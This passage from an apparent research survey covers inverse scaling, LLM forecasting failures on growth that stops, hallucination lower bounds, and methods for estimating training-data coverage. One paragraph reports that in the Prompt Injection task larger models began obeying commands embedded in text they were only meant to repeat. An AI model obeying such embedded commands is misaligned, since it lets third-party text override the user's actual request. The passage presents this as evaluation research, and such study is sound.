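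A model might also answer "No" on Modus Tollens because it rejects the premise that John must have a dog if he has any pet. That premise is odd, since he could have a cat. If so, the task is another case of a strong prior. We can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

### Why better use of instructions may not be enough

A model could get better at using instructions and yet follow one less often, as Memo Trap shows. One of its prompts asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The model's memory of the saying makes the well-known ending, "fonder", more likely, while the instruction makes "heavy" more likely.

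Bayes' rule, which also explained the cipher errors described earlier, gives a simple way to combine the two influences:

odds of the requested ending = strength of the instruction ÷ odds favoring the memorized ending.

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the idea.

| Model | Odds favoring "fonder" from memory | Strength of the instruction favoring "heavy" | Combined odds | Chance of writing "heavy" |
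|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 2 to 1 for "heavy" | 67% |
| Larger | 100 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 for "fonder" | 17% |
| Still larger | 100 to 1 | 500 to 1 | 5 to 1 for "heavy" | 83% |

The larger model gives the instruction more than three times as much weight as the small one does, but it fails more often because its preference for the familiar ending, "fonder", is 33 times as strong. The still larger model has the same preference but makes much better use of the instruction, so it succeeds.

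There is some reason to expect this kind of recovery. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often "fonder" follows those words, so the preference for "fonder" should stop growing once the model's estimate is about right, while its use of instructions could keep improving. But it may not improve enough, or may do so only in models larger than any yet built.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. On Resisting Correction, inverse scaling was stronger in some models trained this way. This may be because a helpful assistant usually fixes typos, so the training strengthened a habit that the task required the model to suppress.

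### U-shaped scaling and the results of later models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the prize tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks, including Redefine. On six tasks it fell and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling, and on the remaining task it improved with size.

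Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. The smallest models can do neither task and answer roughly at random. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they are consistently wrong. The largest can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks. This explanation fits NeQA well, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and didn't test it.

Even when performance follows a U-shaped curve, the recovery in larger models can be limited. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. On NeQA, even the best result was close to chance.

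Changes to the prompt helped more reliably. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, performance on the four remaining tasks no longer fell steadily as models got larger. In terms of the invented odds, the example strengthens the instruction. Also asking for intermediate steps raised accuracy on Modus Tollens to almost 100% at every model size, but on Redefine it helped only the largest model, by about 6 percentage points.

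McKenzie and colleagues report uneven results for GPT-4. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. It was also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, but on Memo Trap it did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must repeat or capitalize sentences without following any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, then declined as larger models started to follow the commands. A trend across three or four model sizes is therefore weak evidence of how well the next size will perform.

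The most recent published results on the prize tasks appear to be from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, on nine of the eleven tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on the two tasks with misleading examples. Memo Trap was again the exception, because Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate on it when it reasoned before answering. (Gema and colleagues also built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, which is a separate effect from model size.)

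These high scores show that most of the old failures were not permanent, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs in general. The three models come from two companies and don't form a series of sizes, so comparing them can't show how accuracy changes with scale. The prize questions have also been public for years, so later models may have trained on them, which would make a request to redefine π less unusual for those models.

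Distractors still cause errors on other material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to questions on a graduate economics exam lowered language models' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. The drop was about 21 points after the researchers excluded questions that a model usually got wrong anyway. Strong results on the prize tasks therefore don't make a model immune to distraction, though the experiment doesn't show that larger models are distracted more.

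### Forecasting growth that later stops

Newer evidence of inverse scaling comes from forecasting. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard benchmarks, and checked whether higher-ranked models made better forecasts. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the rankings by capability and forecast accuracy match exactly, and −1 that they are reversed, with the strongest model forecasting worst.

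Their first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build empires. The researchers paused a game between computer players partway through and gave each model a written report on the state of the game world. The model then forecast quantities such as the size of a civilization's treasury. For each quantity, it gave a range of estimates, from a low one that the outcome should exceed 90% of the time to a high one that it should exceed only 10% of the time.

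| Data | Range of the forecast | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | Shortest | +0.67 |
| Strategy game | Longest | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | Up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
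| Modern US influenza | All ranges combined | +0.14, not distinguishable from zero |

The simulated epidemics tested a possible explanation. Each grew exponentially until a public-health measure slowed its spread, and case numbers then peaked and fell. Models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and had to forecast the rest. In the control, the numbers rose in a straight line and then dropped suddenly. Stronger models forecast the epidemics worse but the straight-line series better, even when the drop was permanent. Sudden drops alone therefore don't explain the result. Stronger models seem to do worse when accelerating growth later stops.

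The high estimates changed most. Stronger models detected the accelerating growth and projected it further, which raised their high estimates but left their low estimates about the same. When the growth stopped, the high estimates were far above the actual values. Projecting a linear trend too far causes a much smaller error.

The measles data matter most for real-world use because they include every season with adequate records in the 35 years before a vaccine became available, 1,339 series in total. Merrill and colleagues also found inverse scaling with COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those cases knowing that the growth had ended abruptly. The measles result is still fairly fragile. Without the three Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. The long-range correlation in the strategy game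 is also uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.72 to −0.02.

Influenza also rises quickly and then falls, but the stronger models did no worse on flu data. Merrill and colleagues explain that flu seasons don't grow explosively enough for the error to appear. The result shows that disease data in general aren't the problem, and that accelerating growth followed by a fall isn't enough to cause the error. There is no clear threshold for how steep the growth must be.

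### Separating size from other differences

Models of different strength also differ in their data, design and post-training, so the correlations alone can't show that size is the cause. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. At each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, one version had only pretraining and the other also had post-training.

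This table shows each version's median error on forecasts 210 days ahead, where lower is better.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Simulated epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, pretraining only | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, with post-training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, pretraining only | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, with post-training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

On the epidemics, both size and post-training increased the error, and together they increased it far more than either did alone. Post-training made the error more than ten times as large in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The simulated populations never exceeded a million people, yet the largest errors had dozens of digits, so even a crude limit on plausible values would have caught those forecasts.

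To treat all four versions alike, the researchers gave them a string of numbers to continue, with no instructions. This input was probably unusual for the two versions with post-training, because such models usually receive requests in a conversational format. The format can't fully explain their errors on the epidemics, since the same versions handled straight-line growth well in the same format, but it might have made those errors worse.

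### How the choice of score can reverse the ranking

The same forecasts can make strong models look better or worse, depending on the score. Many forecasting benchmarks ask yes/no questions, such as whether cases will exceed 500, and use the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Merrill and colleagues instead used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up that squared difference over every possible threshold:

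CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and *y* is the actual outcome. The term 1[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *z* is at least *y*, and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

In an invented example, the true number of cases turns out to be 1,000. Forecast A gave a 70% chance of more than 500 cases and a 10% chance of more than 2,000. Forecast B gave a 90% chance of more than 500 and a 10% chance of more than 50,000. B does better on whether cases would exceed 500, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.09 for A. But B also gave too high a probability of exceeding every threshold between 1,000 and 50,000. If each forecast spreads its probability evenly between the stated points, and we ignore the top tenth of each, the CRPS is about 200 for A and over 14,000 for B.

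The strategy-game forecasts showed the same reversal. For the quantities that could fall sharply, the correlation with capability was −0.51 under CRPS, but +0.50 when the researchers turned the same forecasts into answers to yes/no questions.

The stronger models were therefore worse forecasters by some measures but better by others. In the measles data, the outcome should have fallen below the high estimate 90% of the time, but at 16 weeks it did so only 21% of the time on average. Stronger models came closer to 90%. They overshot less often than they undershot, but some of their overshoots were enormous, and a few enormous errors can dominate an average. A stronger model might therefore be more useful to an official predicting whether cases will pass an alert level than to one deciding how many hospital beds to buy.

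### Is this unfamiliarity or too much trust in a trend?

The forecasting failures seem to come more from relying too heavily on a trend than from a lack of relevant training data. Epidemics that rise and fall, bubbles, and currency reforms are all common subjects in text. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models about the economies in their hyperinflation data, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers.

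In one response, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in Brazil during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. The response mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

Still, the presentation may have caused part of the problem, since an unlabeled column of numbers contains little to suggest an epidemic. Adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease shrank the 20-week correlation for measles from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though models may also have memorized the course of that pandemic. Labeling the hyperinflation data made no difference.

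The failure resembles one caused by a strong prior, but unlike in Redefine, nothing in the prompt contradicts the model's expectation that the trend will continue. The rule behind the numbers changes only after the forecast begins, so this is closer to concept shift than to an unfamiliar input.

The study didn't include more recent models, such as those that scored highest on ARC-AGI-3. They may do better, but the problem showed no sign of fading among the strongest models in the study.

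### Wrong answers where smaller models gave none

A larger model can be more accurate but harder to rely on if it gives wrong answers where a smaller one gave no answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied this in 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The researchers classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that it didn't answer the question.

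Zhou and colleagues found that larger models and those with more post-training gave more correct answers but avoided fewer questions, so a larger share of the questions they didn't answer correctly got wrong answers. In an invented example, a small model answers 30 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a larger one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The larger model has twice the accuracy, but it gives a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly (35 of 40), compared with 29% for the small model (20 of 70).

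Size and post-training both contributed to the wrong answers. BLOOM and LLaMA include pairs of models with the same pretraining, one with post-training and one without. The versions with post-training avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Among models without post-training, larger ones gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

Much of what the researchers counted as avoidance by the small models was text that didn't address the question, so these models weren't necessarily being cautious. But a user can at least see that something has gone wrong, as with the looping text that Ivgi and colleagues found in weaker models.

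The models also didn't avoid answering much more often as questions became harder. Most had no range of difficulty, even among easy questions, in which errors were very unlikely. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, including on questions they recognized as hard.

This study bears on unusual inputs only indirectly, because difficulty for people isn't the same as unfamiliarity to a model. The most relevant part is the geography task. Models had to name the largest city within a given distance of a starting city, and the researchers measured difficulty by how little known the starting city was, which is probably a fair guide to how rarely it appears in training text.

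These results are now mainly of historical interest. The study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these examples as anecdotal, and both models are now old. When comparing a new model with an old one, it is still useful to count wrong answers as well as right ones, because an increase in accuracy can hide an increase in errors.

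### When the prompt makes a larger model look worse

Some cases of inverse scaling may come from the prompt. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. The larger models tended to write longer answers, and Hakim argues that the extra elaboration introduced mistakes.

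To test this, Hakim gave those 115 problems to seven models again with instructions to be brief. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the smaller models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. The smaller models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8.

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
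| MMLU-STEM (science and math) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

The ranking reversed on only two benchmarks, which together supplied 24 problems. There are also several reasons to doubt that brevity alone caused the improvement.

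Hakim chose these problems because the larger models had failed on them with one particular prompt. Some of those failures were probably due to that prompt's exact wording, so almost any new prompt would have raised the larger models' scores. The experiment didn't include a reworded prompt of normal length, which would have shown how much of the gain was due to brevity.

Scoring may also have contributed to the gap. A program extracted the answers from responses of at most 512 tokens and marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the ordinary prompt didn't specify an answer format, while the brief prompt specified the letter of the chosen option. Larger models might have reached the right answer under both prompts but stated it in a form the program could read only under the brief one. The BoolQ results fit this explanation, because the ordinary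 prompt there already specified only "Yes" or "No", and requesting brevity didn't narrow the gap. But Hakim checked a random sample of 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. Even so, errors could be more common among the problems where large models seemed to fail.

Whatever the exact cause, the experiment shows that a smaller model's lead can disappear when the prompt changes. This finding doesn't undermine the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which mostly compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so long-winded responses couldn't have lowered the scores. Hakim's problems also came from standard benchmarks and weren't designed to be unfamiliar.

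Stronger models can also cope better with small changes to a request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure of reliability across slightly different versions of each prompt. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% on the stricter measure, while the weaker Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. A stronger model is therefore usually worth trying on unusual requests, provided that the comparison includes prompts where a familiar answer would be wrong and specifies the answer's length and format for both models.

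## Estimating how well the training data cover a task

Knowing in advance that a task is probably rare in a model's training data makes it easier to guard against the failures described so far. Anyone can check this for a few models, including the Pythia family and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, because their developers have published the data. For most commercial models, users have to rely on indirect signs of rarity.

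### Tools for searching published data

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) describes a search engine that counts how often a phrase occurs in collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted in dictionary order by the words that start there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program only has to find the first and last. If the entries beginning with "in reverse alphabetical order" filled rows 1,001 to 1,629, the count would be 629. For 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 40 steps of halving the part of the list left to search, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

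Sometimes an exact phrase matters less than whether two terms appear in the same document. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides a tool that finds documents containing a combination of terms, such as "Dante" and "Florence". It also reports general properties of ten collections, including how many documents are duplicates.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a model's response instead. It finds the longest passages in the response that occur word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds. A match shows that the wording was in the data, but not that the document caused the response or that the statement is true.

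What to search for depends on the task.

| What the task depends on | What to search for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Documents that mention both the subject and the answer | "Dante" with "Florence" |
| A passage of text | One sentence of 10 to 16 words | A line from the middle of *Moby-Dick* |
| A procedure | Its name, and worked examples with other numbers | "slope between two points" |
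| A kind of code | Function names and very short fragments | A call to a library's main function |

### How to read a count

An exact-match count is a minimum because the search misses copies with a different line break or a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one, as Nik Khah (2026) points out in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*. Searching for a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero matches, even when the collection contained many copies of the novel it came from, so searching for shorter sentences works better.

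A search can also return zero because it failed. To catch this, Nik Khah began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and rejected the batch if that phrase returned zero.

Exact matching has particular trouble with code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15 when someone had renamed the variables. Each new name breaks the match, even though the program still does the same thing.

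Counts can also be too high because of duplicates. About half of the documents in RedPajama, one of the collections that Elazar and colleagues studied, are duplicates. Fifty copies of a press release may help a model memorize it, but they show the model only one way of stating the facts it contains.

### Do higher counts go with better answers?

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this on arithmetic using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often numbers occur in the Pile, the model's training data. In the multiplication test, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They then compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers with its accuracy on the rarest tenth.

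Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the common numbers than on the rare ones. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data, so no single count can define what is rare for every task. A count is most useful when compared with the count for a similar task that the model does well.

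Razeghi and colleagues didn't claim that frequency caused the gap. Small and round numbers are common in text, and they are also easier to multiply.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found evidence that having more relevant training documents causes models to answer trivia questions more accurately. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

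They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full collection of documents and once after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. Deletion made little difference for questions that had few, because both models did badly on them.

These counts were rough. In a check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But simpler counts, of the subject or the answer alone, were worse. They no longer predicted accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous person's birthplace may rarely be mentioned, so the number of pages about the person is a poor guide to whether a model can name the birthplace.

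### Newer models store more rare facts than they can recall

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Newer results suggest this estimate was too pessimistic, at least about storing facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, which band first played at a certain club, and where that band first played).

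GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts, identified by low traffic to their Wikipedia pages, were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than common ones, but the gap in recall was often over 25 points. Writing out their reasoning helped models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

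A low count is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a strong model lacks a fact, but it still suggests that the model may fail to answer a direct question about that fact correctly. This applies mainly to facts on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. It may not apply to a fact that appears only in the minutes of one town council.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4, which produced 24% of the reference facts about the least popular subjects and 39% about the most popular. Its accuracy differed less. 76% of its statements about the least popular subjects were correct, compared with 79% for the most popular, so its main problem with obscure subjects was leaving facts out. DeepSeek V3.2 was both less complete and less accurate on obscure subjects.

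### Facts need repetition, but procedures can transfer

Counting the training documents that contain the answer makes sense when a question asks for a birthplace, but much less when it requires a calculation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied this difference in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had more or less weight in training, without retraining the model for each document.

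"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on models' responses to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical reasoning problems. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller of two models and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical problem almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to do that kind of problem, and a document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others.

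The researchers chose easy mathematics problems that the models could already do, so the study doesn't show that procedures always transfer to rare cases. GPT-J's trouble with multiplication suggests that they sometimes don't. But after eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and no accuracy gap between common and rare inputs, probably because the task only requires adding a zero. On converting years to months, its accuracy was 45.4% and the gap was 55 points.

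In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They tracked how the models moved from relying on how often each entity appears in the pretraining data to using a procedure. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but France appears 211.5 million times in OLMo 2's pretraining data and Brazil 67.3 million times.

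Early in training, models tended to choose the name that had appeared more often in their training data. They then favored either the first name or the last, and only later compared the values. The same order of phases appeared in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some models skipped phases on some tasks.

When Chan and colleagues trained small models on data in which all the countries were about equally common, the early preference for frequent names was weaker and the models learned the comparison sooner. With the ordinary frequencies of country names, the bias shrank during training but never quite disappeared. So even a model that has learned a procedure may be less accurate when the right answer is the less common name.

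### The chance that the next fact is new

A search shows how common one fact is. To judge a whole family of facts, such as the birthdays of local politicians, it helps to estimate how many are missing from the training data. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces a method for this to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

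Suppose you collect 10,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you pick a mention at random and treat it as the last to arrive, it was new only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else, which is true of 2,000 of them. The chance that the next mention gives a birthday not already in the collection is therefore about 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%.

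The same result follows from the probabilities. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that any one mention concerns fact *i*, and let *n* be the number of mentions, each drawn independently. Fact *i* is absent from all of them with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the average chance that the next mention is new is

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.

Fact *i* appears exactly once with probability *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by *n* gives the average share of mentions that are one-offs:

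Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *pᵢ* in each term, which is close to 1 for rare facts. The second sum is larger by at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 percentage points in this example.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. If the other 8,000 mentions were of just 500 celebrities, 2,000 of the 2,500 people, or 80%, would appear only once, but the estimate would still be 20%.

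Copying breaks the assumption that mentions are independent. If another site had copied 1,000 of the one-off mentions, there would be 11,000 mentions and only 1,000 one-offs. The estimate would fall to 9%, even though the copies added no new information. The count should therefore exclude copies.

### A lower bound on invented answers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connected this estimate to language models' errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to prompts and to "I don't know" answers.

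A model can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training data, so a guess is right about once in 365 times. Pretraining also teaches the model to match text that usually states a birthday and seldom says that it is unknown. The model therefore tends to state birthdays even for people it has no information about. If 20% of new mentions would concern such people, nearly 20% of the model's answers should be wrong.

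The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that are one-offs, leaving out any that say "I don't know". *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more likely responses with how often those responses occur in the training distribution.

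For the 10,000 birthday mentions, the third term is about 0.90. Even with δ at zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.90, which is negative and so doesn't constrain the error rate. With 100 million examples and the same share of one-offs, the third term shrinks to about 0.015, and the error rate must be at least 18%. The 20% from the small sample is a reasonable rough expectation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

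The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- **The facts are arbitrary.** Each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This fits birthdays but not sums, which a model can work out.
- **The questions match the training data.** The error rate is an average over questions as common as those in training. Users who ask mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.
- **The training data are correct.** Mistakes in the data would probably add to the errors.
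- **The model is calibrated.** Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which raises δ and weakens the bound.

The bound therefore applies to pretrained models and doesn't make invented answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer from a fixed database, use a calculator for arithmetic and decline all other questions.

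In simulations from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), invented answers rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved the invented answers.

Many real subjects lie between arbitrary facts and arithmetic. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results dated after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models recovered some of the true results exactly, and they made more such discoveries when their training data contained more one-off facts. In these fields, known examples make some unseen statements more plausible than others, so some of what a model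 says beyond its data is better than a blind guess.

### Stand-ins for a closed model's training data

If the training data are private, counting relevant documents in an open collection can be a reasonable way to estimate how well the data cover a fact. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five collections. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

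Coverage of exact sentences varies much more between collections than coverage of facts. For 747 sentences from six novels, Nik Khah found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between OLMo 2's pretraining data and the Pile. The trivia questions ranged from obscure to very famous subjects, while these sentences all came from well-known books, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an open collection is a better guide to whether a closed model's training data contain a particular fact than to whether they contain a particular sentence.

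If a model's weights are public but its training data aren't, its internal representations may also help estimate coverage. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to use a model's representation of a term to estimate how often the term occurred in training. An estimator built on one model worked on another without any counts from the second model's data.

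Other stand-ins are easier to obtain, but each can mislead.

| Stand-in | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Public code repositories | How much code uses a language or library | It misses private and machine-written code, and a repository can hold ten lines or a million |
| Web pages or page views | How much people write or read about a subject | Developers filter web pages before training, and page views measure readers, not text |
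| Amount of text in a language | How much practice a model has had with the language | A model may use knowledge that it learned in another language |
| A date after the training cutoff | Whether text about an event could be in the data | New cases may follow old patterns, as with the later Jeopardy! clues |

Researchers have used repository counts to judge how rare esoteric programming languages are. Like the other methods, these counts can't account for synthetic data, which developers generate with other models, or for the examples used in post-training. Either may matter even if it makes up little of the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 chat model, post-training data make up only about 0.03% of all training tokens. Yet when that model correctly solved a competition problem, OLMoTrace found one step of its calculation word for word in the post-training data.

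The experiments by Chan and colleagues also show that a model may need little data to learn a task. Their small models learned to compare countries when synthetic examples of that task made up 0.1% of the training data, about a million tokens, but not when they made up 0.01%. A developer could easily add a million tokens of examples of a task that is almost absent from the web.

A task may be less rare than it seems because some of the training data are hidden, but good pretraining coverage can mask a gap in post-training, as in Seegmiller and Preum's experiment.

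Another problem is that rare things are often hard in themselves, so a model may fail on them for either reason. A little-used programming language may have confusing rules, and an uncommon disease may have vague symptoms. Kandpal and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty by checking how well people answered the same questions, and people did best on the rarest ones. However, those people could read the relevant text, so the check doesn't show that the rare questions were easy to answer from memory. Comparing a common and a rare version of the same task separates rarity from difficulty more cleanly.

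Finally, a task can look unusual but have a familiar structure. Perhaps nobody has published a spreadsheet for scheduling volunteers at a lighthouse museum, but there are many rosters for hospitals and shops. Searching for "shift schedule" would therefore give a better idea of what the model has learned than searching for "lighthouse", which would make the task look rare. A task can also look more familiar than it is, as the nearly solved boards of the 15 puzzle did.

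### A checklist to use before relying on a model

1. **Write down what a correct answer depends on.** List the facts, procedures, languages and formats separately, because one may be rare while the others are common.
2. **Choose what to search.** Use the model's own training data if they are public, including post-training data. Otherwise use at least two open collections.
3. **Test the search tool.** Look up a phrase that you know is there before you believe a zero.
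4. **Search for the underlying content.** Try other names and spellings. For a procedure, look for examples with different details.
5. **Read some of the results.** Check that they contain what the task needs, and ignore copies.
6. **Compare the count with a familiar case.** Use a similar task that the same model handles well.
7. **For a family of arbitrary facts, estimate the share of mentions that are one-offs.** If it is high, expect invented answers unless the model can look the facts up or decline.
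8. **For a closed model, combine stand-ins that have different weaknesses.** For example, use both page counts and an open collection.
9. **If the signs conflict, treat the task as rare.** Test the model on cases with known answers before you rely on it.

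## Comparing common and rare versions of the same task

A matched pair is two versions of a task that are equally hard in principle, one common in training text and the other rare. Comparing a model's performance on the two can help show whether it does badly because the task is unfamiliar or just because it is hard. If the model does much worse on the rare version, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. The test doesn't require access to the training data, and it also picks up the effects of post-training, which a search of web text misses.

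### How to build a matched pair

Suppose a company's financial year starts on May 1, and its accountants want a model to assign invoices to the right quarter. Most text about quarters probably follows the calendar year, so the company's version of the task is rare.

1. **Choose the common version.** The model assigns each invoice to a calendar quarter. An invoice dated August 20 belongs in the third.
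2. **Change one thing to make the rare version.** Keep the same invoices and the same prompt, but state that the year starts on May 1. August 20 now falls in the second quarter.
3. **Check that both versions are equally hard.** A short program should need the same steps for each. A person with a printed list of the quarters should be about as fast and accurate on one as on the other.
4. **Remove items that have the same answer under both rules.** A model that ignored the instruction would get these right by accident. This example has none, because every month changes quarter.
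5. **Ask each question several times.** Use the settings that the finished system will use, since a model's answers can vary from one try to the next.
6. **Calculate the gap in accuracy and its margin of error.**

The wrong answers can also help explain why the model fails. If most August invoices end up in the third quarter, the model is using the calendar year despite the instruction, which suggests a strong prior. If the errors follow no pattern, the model may be misreading the dates.

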